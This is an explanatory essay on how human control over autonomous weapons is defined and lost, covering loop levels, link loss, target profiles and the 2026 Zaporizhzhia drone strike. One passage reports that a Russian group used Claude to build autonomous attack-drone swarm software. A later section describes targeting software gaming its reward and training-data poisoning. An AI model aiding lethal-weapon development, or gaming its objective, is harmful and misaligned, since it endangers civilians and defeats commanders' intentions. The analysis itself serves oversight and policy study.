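# How Human Control over Autonomous Weapons Is Lost, and What Could Preserve It

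## What human control of a weapon consists of

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some have been in service for decades. Since 1980 the US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. It has an automatic mode for when there are too many missiles for a person to follow. Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters, dates from the early 1990s. Since then, sensors and software have become able to distinguish many more kinds of object, and many more armed forces can afford them. Governments, military lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over how much of an attack must stay in human hands. Much of the argument comes from their disagreement about what "control" means.

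### Autonomous, remotely piloted and advisory systems

Most discussions start from the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The operator is the person who launches, supervises or can stop the weapon, and the commander is the person who authorises its use. The 2012 version said "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been removed, but the change matters little because the new text defines an operator as a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that in June 2026 the White House ordered a revision within 90 days, so quotations of the definition should include its date.

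Nothing in the definition requires the weapon to be clever. Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, points out that a landmine has full autonomy in attacking and almost no capacity for anything else. (The directive exempts mines.)

A remotely piloted weapon differs from an autonomous one because its crew, though far from the aircraft, still decides whether to fire. The British government told Parliament in 2012 that its Reaper drones released weapons only on the flight crew's command. By then the drones had fired 293 missiles and dropped 52 bombs in Afghanistan. The statement appears in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36.

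A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. It does not fire weapons itself. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so on its face it does not cover a program that draws up a target list for crewed aircraft, no matter how much that list determines who is attacked. CSIS wants to close that gap by treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

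The Pentagon places semi-autonomous weapons between autonomous and remotely piloted ones. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on how it is used. A homing missile that locks on after launch qualifies if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. If a crew fires the same missile into an area where nobody has picked out a target, then on a plain reading it is an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier,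 and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's directive does not specify whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks.

### Where a person can act in an attack

Armed forces break an attack into steps, which they call the targeting cycle or the kill chain. The number of steps varies with the doctrine, but five are enough to describe the process.

The first step is to use sensors to find a possible target, such as a column of vehicles on a road. A person can choose where to point the sensors and can also look at the picture they produce.

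The next step is to identify the vehicles. A machine does this by comparing sensor data with a target profile, the pattern it treats as a target, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle or the frequency of a radar. A person can check the match against facts that no profile contains, such as that villagers have been fleeing along that road since morning.

Someone then has to decide whether to attack. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The person deciding can refuse, wait, ask for another look, or approve the attack with advance limits, which are restrictions set before launch on target type, area, duration and number of attacks.

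During the strike itself, the remaining human control is the veto window, the time a person has to stop an attack after learning of it. This may be minutes or no time at all. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes a future air-to-air missile that uses a vision algorithm to search for its target while out of radio contact. Nobody can overrule it after launch. If a weapon does have a radio link, somebody must decide beforehand what it will do if it loses contact with its operator, which is called its lost-link behaviour.

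Last, people assess what the weapon hit. This is too late to protect anyone hit by the first strike, but it helps people decide whether to strike again, and it is often their first chance to learn that the target profile was wrong.

Machines can take over these steps separately. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) contrasts precision-guided munitions, which move and detonate on their own after a person has chosen the target, with a Samsung sentry gun that detects targets by itself but does not fire by itself. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon can acquire, track, identify and prioritise potential targets, cue them to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to impact, and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator selects the targets. The classification does not depend on what the operator knows when selecting them.

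### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for human control is the "loop". A person is in the loop if each attack needs that person's approval, on the loop if the person can only stop an attack already under way, and out of the loop if the person can neither approve nor stop an attack after launch. The roboticist Noel Sharkey's finer scale, which Kalpouzos reproduces, includes distinctions that this shorthand omits.

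| Sharkey's level | What the program does | What the person does | Loop label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose | Selects the target and starts any attack | In |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | In |
| 3 | Selects the target | Must approve before the attack | In |
| 4 | Selects the target | Has limited time to veto | On |
| 5 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Nothing | Out |

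Sharkey thinks only the first two levels could be morally justified. "In the loop" also covers the third, so a government can promise a human in the loop and deliver an arrangement Sharkey would reject. The label describes a person's position in the sequence, but not what they know, how long they have to decide, or whether they can realistically refuse.

An operator "on the loop" can intervene only with enough time and a working mechanism, either a communication link or physical controls. A working paper before the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019), the UN forum on these weapons, adds that such supervision is "not a panacea" even when these conditions are met. Operators may lack a clear picture of the situation, and they are prone to automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

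The label can also change while the machine stays the same. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. As Just Security points out, the drone could plausibly do more on its own, but company design and operating procedure limit it. A new procedure could allow it to act with less human involvement.

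Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, would drop the loop language for nearly the opposite reason. He objects that it suggests continuous human oversight, which many ordinary weapons have never had. Horowitz says the directive deliberately omits the words "human in the loop", though senior officials still cite this nonexistent requirement. In this view, the control that matters comes earlier, when a commander authorises force and an operator launches the weapon.

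Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among three groups: developers who choose training data and build the interface, commanders who decide where and against what the weapon may operate, and operators who watch it and can end an attack. Operators may have the least control of the three, though public debate treats them as the main safeguard. But developers and commanders make their decisions in advance, so their control depends on how well they can predict what the weapon will encounter and do. A developer cannot know which village the weapon will fly over, and a commander seldom knows exactly how the software will behave there.

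### Meaningful human control

In March 2013 a British minister promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". The group Article 36 compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. In the note, the ministry wrote that it was "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data. It added that such firing would be legal if the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly. The promise and the note are consistent only if "human control" means very little. The group observed that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough.

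It therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

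The last three words of the formula, "over individual attacks", matter because the law of war attaches duties to each attack. Article 36 (2016) feared that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "attack" until one approval covered a whole campaign. On this argument, a machine that goes from one attack to the next without fresh human judgment is no longer under human control, even if somebody approved the mission. The group's practical rule was that, in environments of equal complexity, operating over a larger area and for longer means less control, because people can wander in or the commander's intentions can change. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that the phrase soon circulated without its last three words, which left it unclear whether people were to control the weapon, some of its functions or each use of it.

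Critics find "meaningful" too vague. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, reports that some take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others think it can include an engineer writing targeting code years earlier. Holland Michel's more serious objection is that a user can have all the equipment needed for control, including a kill switch, and never touch it. Article 36 had already conceded that the word is vague. It marks a threshold that states still have to define, and they would have to do the same for "appropriate" or "effective".

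*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for such control, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Tracing requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who was in a position to understand what it could do and to see that others could rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour.

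A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. In an example from the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a commander authorises an attack on a legitimate target, but the two sides agree to stop fighting before the weapon arrives. The paper classes such a strike as an unintended engagement. If the weapon flies on, it fails tracking because its behaviour does not change when the reason for the attack has gone. Tracing may still hold, since the commander knew how the weapon worked. Tracing can also fail while tracking holds. A weapon may hit just what its users would have wanted even though its developers understand only the software, its operator understands only the battlefield, and nobody understands enough of both.

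A weapon could in principle meet both conditions with nobody in the loop, and it might meet neither even if a person approves every strike. This makes the account much more useful than the loop labels, but it is also hard to apply. There is no way to measure how well a weapon responds to human reasons, and tracing identifies someone who can answer for an attack but doesn't give that person any means of stopping it.

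### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In its 2018 paper, the United States explained that it chose this wording because an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the system recommends. Automation can also serve human intentions better by taking control away, as when an Air Force system takes over from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, since a gun defending a ship against missiles leaves less room for human involvement than other weapons do. Horowitz adds that "meaningful human control" implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons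 do not meet.

The two camps hardly differ on the operator who presses the button by reflex. One of Article 36's two founding premises is that pressing "fire" on a computer's indication, without clarity or awareness, is not human control in any substantive sense. The camps disagree over whether there should be a fixed minimum. The American position has its own weakness here, because "appropriate" has no formal definition, and a standard that varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon is very hard to fail. The United States has kept this position anyway. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US delegation at the Geneva talks in March 2026 refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

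### Two senses of emancipation

People sometimes speak of robots "emancipating" themselves, which can mean two very different things. A machine may act against its orders. Or, without any disobedience, people may hand over one function after another, each time for a reason that looks sound, until they have little left to do.

Kalpouzos uses "emancipation" in both senses without distinguishing them. The "emancipation of his mechanical creations" that man has always worried about belongs with the stories of the Golem and Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, although the apprentice is a loose fit, since his broom does exactly what he ordered and he cannot stop it. Later in the article, Kalpouzos reads Sharkey's five levels as a scale on which weapon emancipation rises as human participation falls. Here the word means the gradual handover of control. On this account, autonomy grows piecemeal, by filling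 gaps, and keeping a person in the loop is "no guarantee" against it, because that person's judgment comes to depend more and more on the machine's.

The second sense is easier to miss because the Pentagon defines a failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed. By this definition, a weapon that chooses targets because its buyers wanted it to has not failed, so no fault report will record that people no longer choose the targets.

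Such a handover can happen in three ways. First, engineers and procurement officials can build the choice of target into the weapon, which reduces the operator's role before the weapon is used. Second, a unit under operational pressure may switch to automatic mode, even though the weapon allows for a human decision, because attacks arrive too fast, jamming cuts the link or there are too few operators. Third, working with machine advice can change how operators behave. They may come to accept the advice too readily, or develop algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative. In both cases the operator still makes the decision, but its quality changes.

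## How design moves the choice of target from operator to machine

A weapon's design determines whether its operator enters one particular target or a type of target, how far and how long the weapon can search, whether it has a radio link, and what it does if the link fails.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that most weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were defensive (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017). The only offensive kind it counted was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it detects a target to dive into. It identified four in service that could do this without an operator, all Israeli: the Harpy, its successors the Harop and the Harpy NG, and the Orbiter 1K. This count appears slightly low, because the survey's chapter on missiles describes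 a British missile, the Dual-Mode Brimstone, that also selected its own targets. Cheap drones with small computers have since made such weapons available to many more armed forces.

### A particular target or a category

In 2017 most guided weapons still attacked only targets a person had assigned to them. Missile engineers call such weapons "autonomous" too, but they use the word much more narrowly than the diplomats who debate autonomous weapons.

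Most drones with machine vision still work this way. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone whose developers announced serial production in May 2025. Operators choose the target, and the drone carries out the strike on its own. Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1583* reports that a new Ukrainian defence centre for AI is steering drones onto targets in the final seconds of flight. The operator of such a drone has seen the vehicle it is about to hit. The operator may have misidentified the vehicle, but the software's mistakes are mostly limited to losing the target or drifting to something next to it.

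With the Brimstone and Norway's Naval Strike Missile, the operator instead assigns an area and a type of target, and the missile searches the area for anything that fits. Before launch, the operator has to judge whether friendly forces, civilians or civilian property there are at risk. This is much harder than deciding whether one visible vehicle is a tank, because the operator has to consider everything that might be in the area when the missile arrives, including things nobody has seen. No person checks that judgment against the object the missile selects.

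Some weapons let either the operator or the machine choose the target. A Brimstone crew can choose the target by marking it with a laser, but without the laser, no one can approve the target after launch. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), Russia spent several months testing target selection by the V2U drone itself, but on some flights a person picked the objective and the software handled only the last stretch. An investigator who finds the same computer in two wrecks therefore cannot tell from the hardware alone whether a person or the software chose each target.

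### What a target profile contains

The operator of a category weapon depends on its target profile, and some objects are much easier to describe in a profile than others. The Harpy searches for radar transmissions, and few civilian objects emit similar signals. For the Naval Strike Missile, operators use photographs of ships to build a target library of silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models. In flight, the missile compares images from its infrared camera with these models to work out a ship's class. The manufacturer, Kongsberg, says the probability of an accidental attack on a civilian ship is close to zero. Boulanin and Verbruggen repeat this claim without giving test results to support it. The claim is more plausible at sea, where there are few objects and warships have distinctive shapes, than it would be for vehicles on a road. Target-recognition software has existed since the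 1970s, but as of 2017 its performance still fell quickly in cluttered surroundings or bad weather.

A target profile can rule out targets that a human operator would attack. The Brimstone searches for armoured vehicles and can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings from their radar image. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harop drones in Nagorno-Karabakh to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers, reportedly with an operator in the loop. A Brimstone working as described would have rejected that bus. The operator presumably attacked it because of who was inside, which a radar image does not show. For the same reason, a profile for armoured vehicles cannot exclude a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

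Weapons also differ in how much of the profile an operator can change. Operators can adjust the Naval Strike Missile's settings to suit the rules of engagement, including the zones where it may attack and the direction from which it approaches. The rules such missiles use to rank matching targets are classified. The Harpy NG can carry several scenarios. If it does not find the preferred target, it is supposed to move on to a secondary one, so an operator who launches it with one radar in mind may destroy another.

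Newer drones often learn their target profile from example images, which makes their errors harder to foresee. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that developers train the model on what a category looks like without showing it the specific object it will attack. An operator can choose "fuel tank" from a menu but has no way of knowing which features the software uses to recognize one.

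### The area and time of search

Even with a fixed profile, the operator's choice of where and how long to search can determine whether most matches are correct. The following example uses invented figures.

Suppose a profile matches 90% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones. An operator sends the weapon to a small area containing 20 military and 400 civilian vehicles. On average, the software correctly matches 18 military vehicles and wrongly matches 8 civilian ones, so 31% of its matches are civilian. Another operator sets a longer search over a wider area that includes a town. Most of the military vehicles drive off during that time, so the weapon is now searching among 4 military and 800 civilian vehicles.

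| | Small area, short search | Wide area, long search |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 20 | 4 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 400 | 800 |
| Right matches (90% of military) | 18 | 3.6 |
| Wrong matches (2% of civilian) | 8 | 16 |
| Share of matches that are wrong | 31% | 82% |

The software is the same in both columns, but the number of civilian vehicles for each military one rises from 20 to 200. The profile is 45 times as likely to match a military vehicle as a civilian one (90 divided by 2), so if there are *r* civilian vehicles for each military vehicle, the share of wrong matches is *r* / (*r* + 45). At 45 civilian vehicles for each military one, half the matches are wrong. To keep that share to a tenth or less, an operator would have to find a place with at most five civilian vehicles for each military one.

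Even if the engineers improved the profile until it caught every military vehicle, the second search would still give 4 right matches and 16 wrong ones, so 80% of its matches would be wrong. To bring that share back to 31%, they would have to cut the rate of false matches tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%. A manufacturer's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a commander who does not also know the traffic in the search area.

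A longer search also raises the chance of a false match, because a weapon that finds no real target keeps looking. If a weapon with the same invented profile searched a road with 30 civilian cars an hour and no military vehicles, 5 cars would pass in 10 minutes, and the chance of at least one false match would be about 10%. In 9 hours, 270 cars would pass, and the chance would be above 99%. These times are the shortest and longest endurance in SIPRI's survey, for the American Switchblade and the Harpy NG, though neither weapon searches for cars in this way. Many loitering weapons destroy themselves if they find no suitable target, but with a profile like this one, a long search will almost always produce a match.

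The calculation assumes that every civilian car has the same small chance of a false match, but real errors are less regular. Software may mistake one kind of lorry for a target nearly every time and never mistake a hatchback. The false-match rate is also likely to be higher in a town, because clutter makes recognition worse, and that would push the figure in the second column above 82%.

In the extreme case, the choice of area almost entirely determines which targets are hit. Around 2024, Ukrainian forces launched ten autonomous drones at Russian positions near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Yahoo's *Ukraine's AI drones entered 'Terminator mode' and killed Russian soldiers*, drawing on an article in New Scientist, reports that the drones were programmed to cover three to five kilometres in about ten minutes without human oversight. Their manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said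 that AI identified the targets, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz also quotes him as saying that his side launches the drones knowing that nothing in the chosen area will survive. If that is accurate, the person who drew the area made the main decision. That decision may be defensible on a front line where only soldiers remain, but the same setting used over a village would kill the people living there.

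### A link for stopping the attack

The operator of the original Harpy had no link to it after launch. The Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K have a mode in which a person watches through the weapon's cameras and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. After aborting, the operator can order the weapon to circle again or destroy itself, and some models can fly home. In 2017, users seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences and to prefer a human operator for targets such as armoured vehicles.

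A useful link has to carry pictures to the operator as well as commands to the weapon, because an operator who cannot see the target cannot tell when to abort.

Armed forces used to treat the lack of such a link as a reason not to buy a weapon. Germany, Britain and the United States all began work on loitering weapons with a fully autonomous attack mode, but none of the programmes got beyond development, including the American Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, which ran from 1990 to 2007. Cost and technical problems contributed to this, but Boulanin and Verbruggen name controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason, and report that the US Air Force was reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

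A link also has drawbacks for the attacker, because an enemy can jam it or detect its signals. Leaving it out affects people on the ground too, since many drone detectors pick up radio signals and a drone without a transmitter sends none. In early July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote that Russia had begun mass use of an autonomous version of its Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, and warned that drone detectors no longer protect people there (Kostenko, 2026, *Russia Is Making Mass Use of Autonomous "Molniya" Drones with Artificial Intelligence in Zaporizhzhia*).

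### When the link fails

When a weapon loses its link to the operator, the most cautious response is to abort, by flying home or self-destructing. The weapon can also continue towards a target the operator has already chosen, though the operator can no longer change that choice. Or it can start searching for a target itself, in which case losing the signal turns a remotely piloted weapon into an autonomous one.

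Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports that the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal. How much control the crew gave up to the AI depends on whether they had already chosen an aircraft when the signal dropped, or had only sent the drone towards a place where aircraft stood. The Ukrainian description fits either case.

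This setting can matter more than the weapon's official label. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a drone needs an operator's approval for each attack, but jamming breaks the link on six flights out of ten, and the drone then searches for targets on its own. On those flights, no human chooses the target. The armed force could still truthfully describe the drone as designed for a human in the loop.

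It would also have trouble finding out what those six drones did. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that when jammed drones fly behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what they detected or attacked, even afterwards. The operator may never learn of a wrong match, and would then have no reason to narrow the profile or the area before the next launch.

### One weapon or a coordinated group

Some weapons also divide targets among themselves, so the operator no longer chooses which weapon attacks which target. Brimstone missiles fired in a salvo, for example, can coordinate so that several do not hit the same vehicle, or so that they strike in a set order. The operator still decides how many to fire and where.

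Assigning each weapon a different target stops an armed force from wasting missiles on one tank, but it also spreads the software's mistakes over more victims. If ten weapons with the invented profile above each attack a different match, on average about three will hit civilian vehicles in the small area and about eight in the wide one. Without coordination, some weapons would hit the same vehicle.

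In 2017 swarms of small drones existed only in research projects, and Boulanin and Verbruggen thought that using them might require a new way of organising command. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that by September 2025 Ukraine had been using swarms in combat for much of the previous year, with the drones in each group coordinating with each other. The account comes from a senior Ukrainian officer and the company that makes the software. A person can still pick the target and let the drones arrange which arrives first, so coordination does not by itself mean that the drones choose their targets.

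A large number of drones does not mean that they coordinate, either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones at Bakhmut a swarm, but if they did not exchange data, they were ten separate weapons launched together. Developers want both properties in one system. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that a Russian group used Claude, the American company Anthropic's AI model, to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of small attack drones. Anthropic described this as an attempt at development, so it does not show that such a swarm is in use.

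### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, first reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. According to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, Fedorov said a drone had struck the station's grounds and damaged cars nearby. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

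On 24 August the New York Times published an investigation that attributed the deaths to a drone with no human pilot. Its sources were Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the investigators who had examined the wreckage. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia builds in large numbers. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and its software picks the final target on the approach, from the kinds of object its developers trained it to recognise. DroneXL reports that the drone failed to get around an apartment building, crashed into a wall and exploded near a group of people sheltering there. The governor had first described a hit on the station's grounds instead. He may have been mistaken that afternoon, or he may have been describing another drone, since about six were flying together.

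The physical evidence is fairly strong. The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. They contained Jetson Orin modules, small robotics computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The Insider reports that Nvidia, which makes the modules, confirmed the identification from the newspaper's photographs and said it does not sell them in Russia, though resellers offer them widely. The data on the module was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts said they had found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code specifying which kinds of object it should recognise and attack.

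The evidence is better about this type of drone than about the particular one that exploded beside the building. Reporters saw and photographed the modules in two wrecked drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. The retellings differ on where the readable module came from. Meduza attributes it to the drone that struck the city, while The Insider first mentions modules from the wreckage of other Russian drones. The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side in the war.

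The claim that the drone chose its own target goes further than this evidence. DroneXL concedes that a missing antenna proves little, because simple autopilots have long been able to fly to fixed coordinates, but argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson. It might still need one, because the V2U uses the same module to match camera images against stored terrain and navigate without satellite signals. The recognition code is much better evidence, but it shows only that the drone could select a target, and DroneXL treats it as proof that the drone was doing so. If the drone hit the wall while still navigating, it may never have selected anything. Only a record of the flight could settle that, and the published accounts mention none. The intended target is also uncertain. The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, say it was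 "probably propane tanks". The safest description is that the drone, which was built to choose its own target and which nobody could steer or stop, killed three people.

Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. There may have been earlier cases. In September 2025 the OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) listed earlier V2U attacks on groups of people, including at markets, but the entry is an AI-generated summary and does not establish whether an operator or the drone chose the targets.

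Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators in this strike "selected a target category, not a victim", but by all the later accounts they had also selected the station. On a generous reading of the Pentagon's definitions, one could even call the drone semi-autonomous, because the operators chose the station and the software decided only which part of it to hit. People had also decided to attack petrol stations in general. The city's acting mayor told CNN that Russian drones had hit them 54 times in 24 days that July, killing four people, though only some of those drones are known to have been autonomous. Local air-defence officials said the autonomous tests had concentrated on pumps and propane tanks, along with military recruitment offices, but did not know why.

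The three people died because the drone failed to fly around a building, and its design left no one able to see them beside the wall or turn it away. The software did not mistake them for a fuel tank, the kind of error in the worked example, or cause an attack on a civilian site against its users' wishes. A pilot might have seen the people and turned the drone away, but might also have reached the station and killed more people there. *Russia's new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes one attack in which a policeman had run into a burning petrol station to help when a second drone came down.

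Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes in order to correct them. If so, leaving out the link makes that harder, because a drone that transmits nothing cannot send back pictures of what went wrong. Ukraine is also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths from these systems had been reported as of late August 2026.

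## Why learned behaviour is hard to foresee and test

The worked example about search areas assumed fixed rates of right and wrong matches, but engineers can only estimate such rates from trials. If the software learned its target profile from example images, the estimates may not hold on another road or in another season, and the commander who relies on them may not find out until the weapon has struck.

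### Programmed rules and trained recognisers

Many older weapons follow rules that a programmer wrote. The American policy group ARI points out that the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems run on plain IF-THEN instructions, so engineers can trace why an input led to an output. For example, a rule might class anything that flies towards the ship above a certain speed as a missile. Such a rule may be bad, and these systems have killed people by mistake, but anyone who reads the rule can work out beforehand that it would also class a friendly jet flying that fast towards the ship as a missile.

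Developers train a recogniser on examples instead of writing rules for it. They collect thousands of images labelled "tank", "lorry" or "car" and run them through a network of calculations with a very large number of adjustable values. A training program repeatedly makes small changes to these values so that wrong labels become rarer. The resulting software labels most of the images correctly, but the developers have no explanation of how it does so. They can read every value in it and still not know whether it recognises tanks by the turret or by the mud around the tracks.

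Learned behaviour is much harder to test than a fixed rule such as a speed limit. A tester can try one object just below the limit and one just above it, and be fairly sure how the system will treat objects at other speeds. But a trained recogniser may give different labels to two pictures that look alike to a person, so a success with one is weak evidence about the other.

Many recognisers also report a confidence figure, which is easy to misread. The software typically calculates a score for each category and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a combine harvester, which was in none of the training images, scores 4 for tank, 1 for lorry and 0 for car. The usual conversion gives tank a share of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or about 94%. That figure only compares "tank" with "lorry" and "car", so it is not the chance that the object is a tank. The software has no category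 for "none of these". Developers can add one, but they would have to train the software on examples of it, and they cannot collect examples of everything.

### Changed conditions

Engineers call software brittle if its performance drops quickly when conditions differ from those in its training. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, add that a difference a person would expect to be irrelevant can cause this drop.

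Maven, the US military's software for finding objects in drone and satellite images, had this problem in 2022. According to ARI, Maven's image recognition had learned from American operations in Afghanistan. Although the software had no bug, it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine at the start of Russia's invasion until its users added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. ARI concludes that neither operators nor the software can be relied on to notice such errors at the time. The Maven case is weak support for this, because its users did notice, but they were looking at the output and had time to compare it with what they knew. The operators of an autonomous weapon may first learn of an error when the weapon attacks the wrong object.

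Varied training data does not solve the problem by itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time they adjust the software, they keep what works best in the European trials. The weapon may then perform badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them. A buyer who asked only about the training data would miss this risk.

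Conditions can also change while the weapon stays on the same front. Trees lose their leaves, crews weld cages over their tanks, and soldiers start driving civilian pickups. More of the software's matches are then wrong, even though the software has not changed.

### Deception by the enemy

An enemy will look for a recogniser's weak points, and ARI describes two ways to exploit them. Someone with access to the training data can plant false examples so that the software consistently labels some kind of civilian vehicle as military, or the reverse. The enemy can also alter objects on the battlefield. Researchers got image-recognition software to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, with high confidence, by sticking pieces of tape on it in a particular pattern.

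ARI takes this as a reason to keep people in or on the loop, since a person can recognise such tricks. Human oversight would help with the stop sign, but not much with corrupted training data, which ARI itself says an operator cannot detect at the time, or with decoys, which have always fooled people too. ARI also notes that an enemy can more easily manipulate an autonomous system whose behaviour is predictable, yet commanders need that predictability to control the weapon.

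Deception can even produce the right result. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a tank crew aiming at a building when an enemy takes over its data feed and sends a fabricated report of civilians outside. By coincidence, civilians really are walking past. If the crew held its fire, it would be doing the right thing, but it would have done the same if the street had been empty. A tester who recorded only outcomes would count the crew's decision as a success.

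### Several autonomous systems at once

An armed force can test a weapon alongside its own equipment but not with the enemy's autonomous weapons, because it does not have their software.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical armed system on border patrol that misreads warning shots as an attack and returns fire. Suppose a similar system patrols the other side of the border. It correctly classifies the first system's fire as an attack and fires back, and the first system is then correct to classify that fire as an attack too. After the first mistake, the exchange can continue without another malfunction, and each system could have passed every test on its own.

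The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of system types. Among *n* types there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five types and 190 for twenty. Testing each of those 190 pairs 300 times would take 57,000 tests, not including any tests of three systems together.

### A goal that misses the commander's intention

Software can recognise every object correctly and still do something the commander did not want, because developers have to turn an intention into a score. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give the example of targeting software that learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. AI researchers call this specification gaming. Suppose the software earns a point for each confirmed target, and analysts can confirm nine out of ten lorries but only two out of ten command posts. The software then earns nine points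 for ten lorries and only two for ten command posts, even though the commander might have preferred a single command post to all ten lorries.

Software can also learn a goal that works in training but fails in other conditions. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In the memo's example, developers reward software for decisions that fit existing doctrine, and it then performs poorly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics.

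More testing won't necessarily reveal either problem. If the testers award points in the same way, the software that proposes only lorries will score highest. Somebody has to look at the list and ask whether it is what the commander meant, and nobody can do that if the weapon is out of contact.

### What a run of clean tests proves

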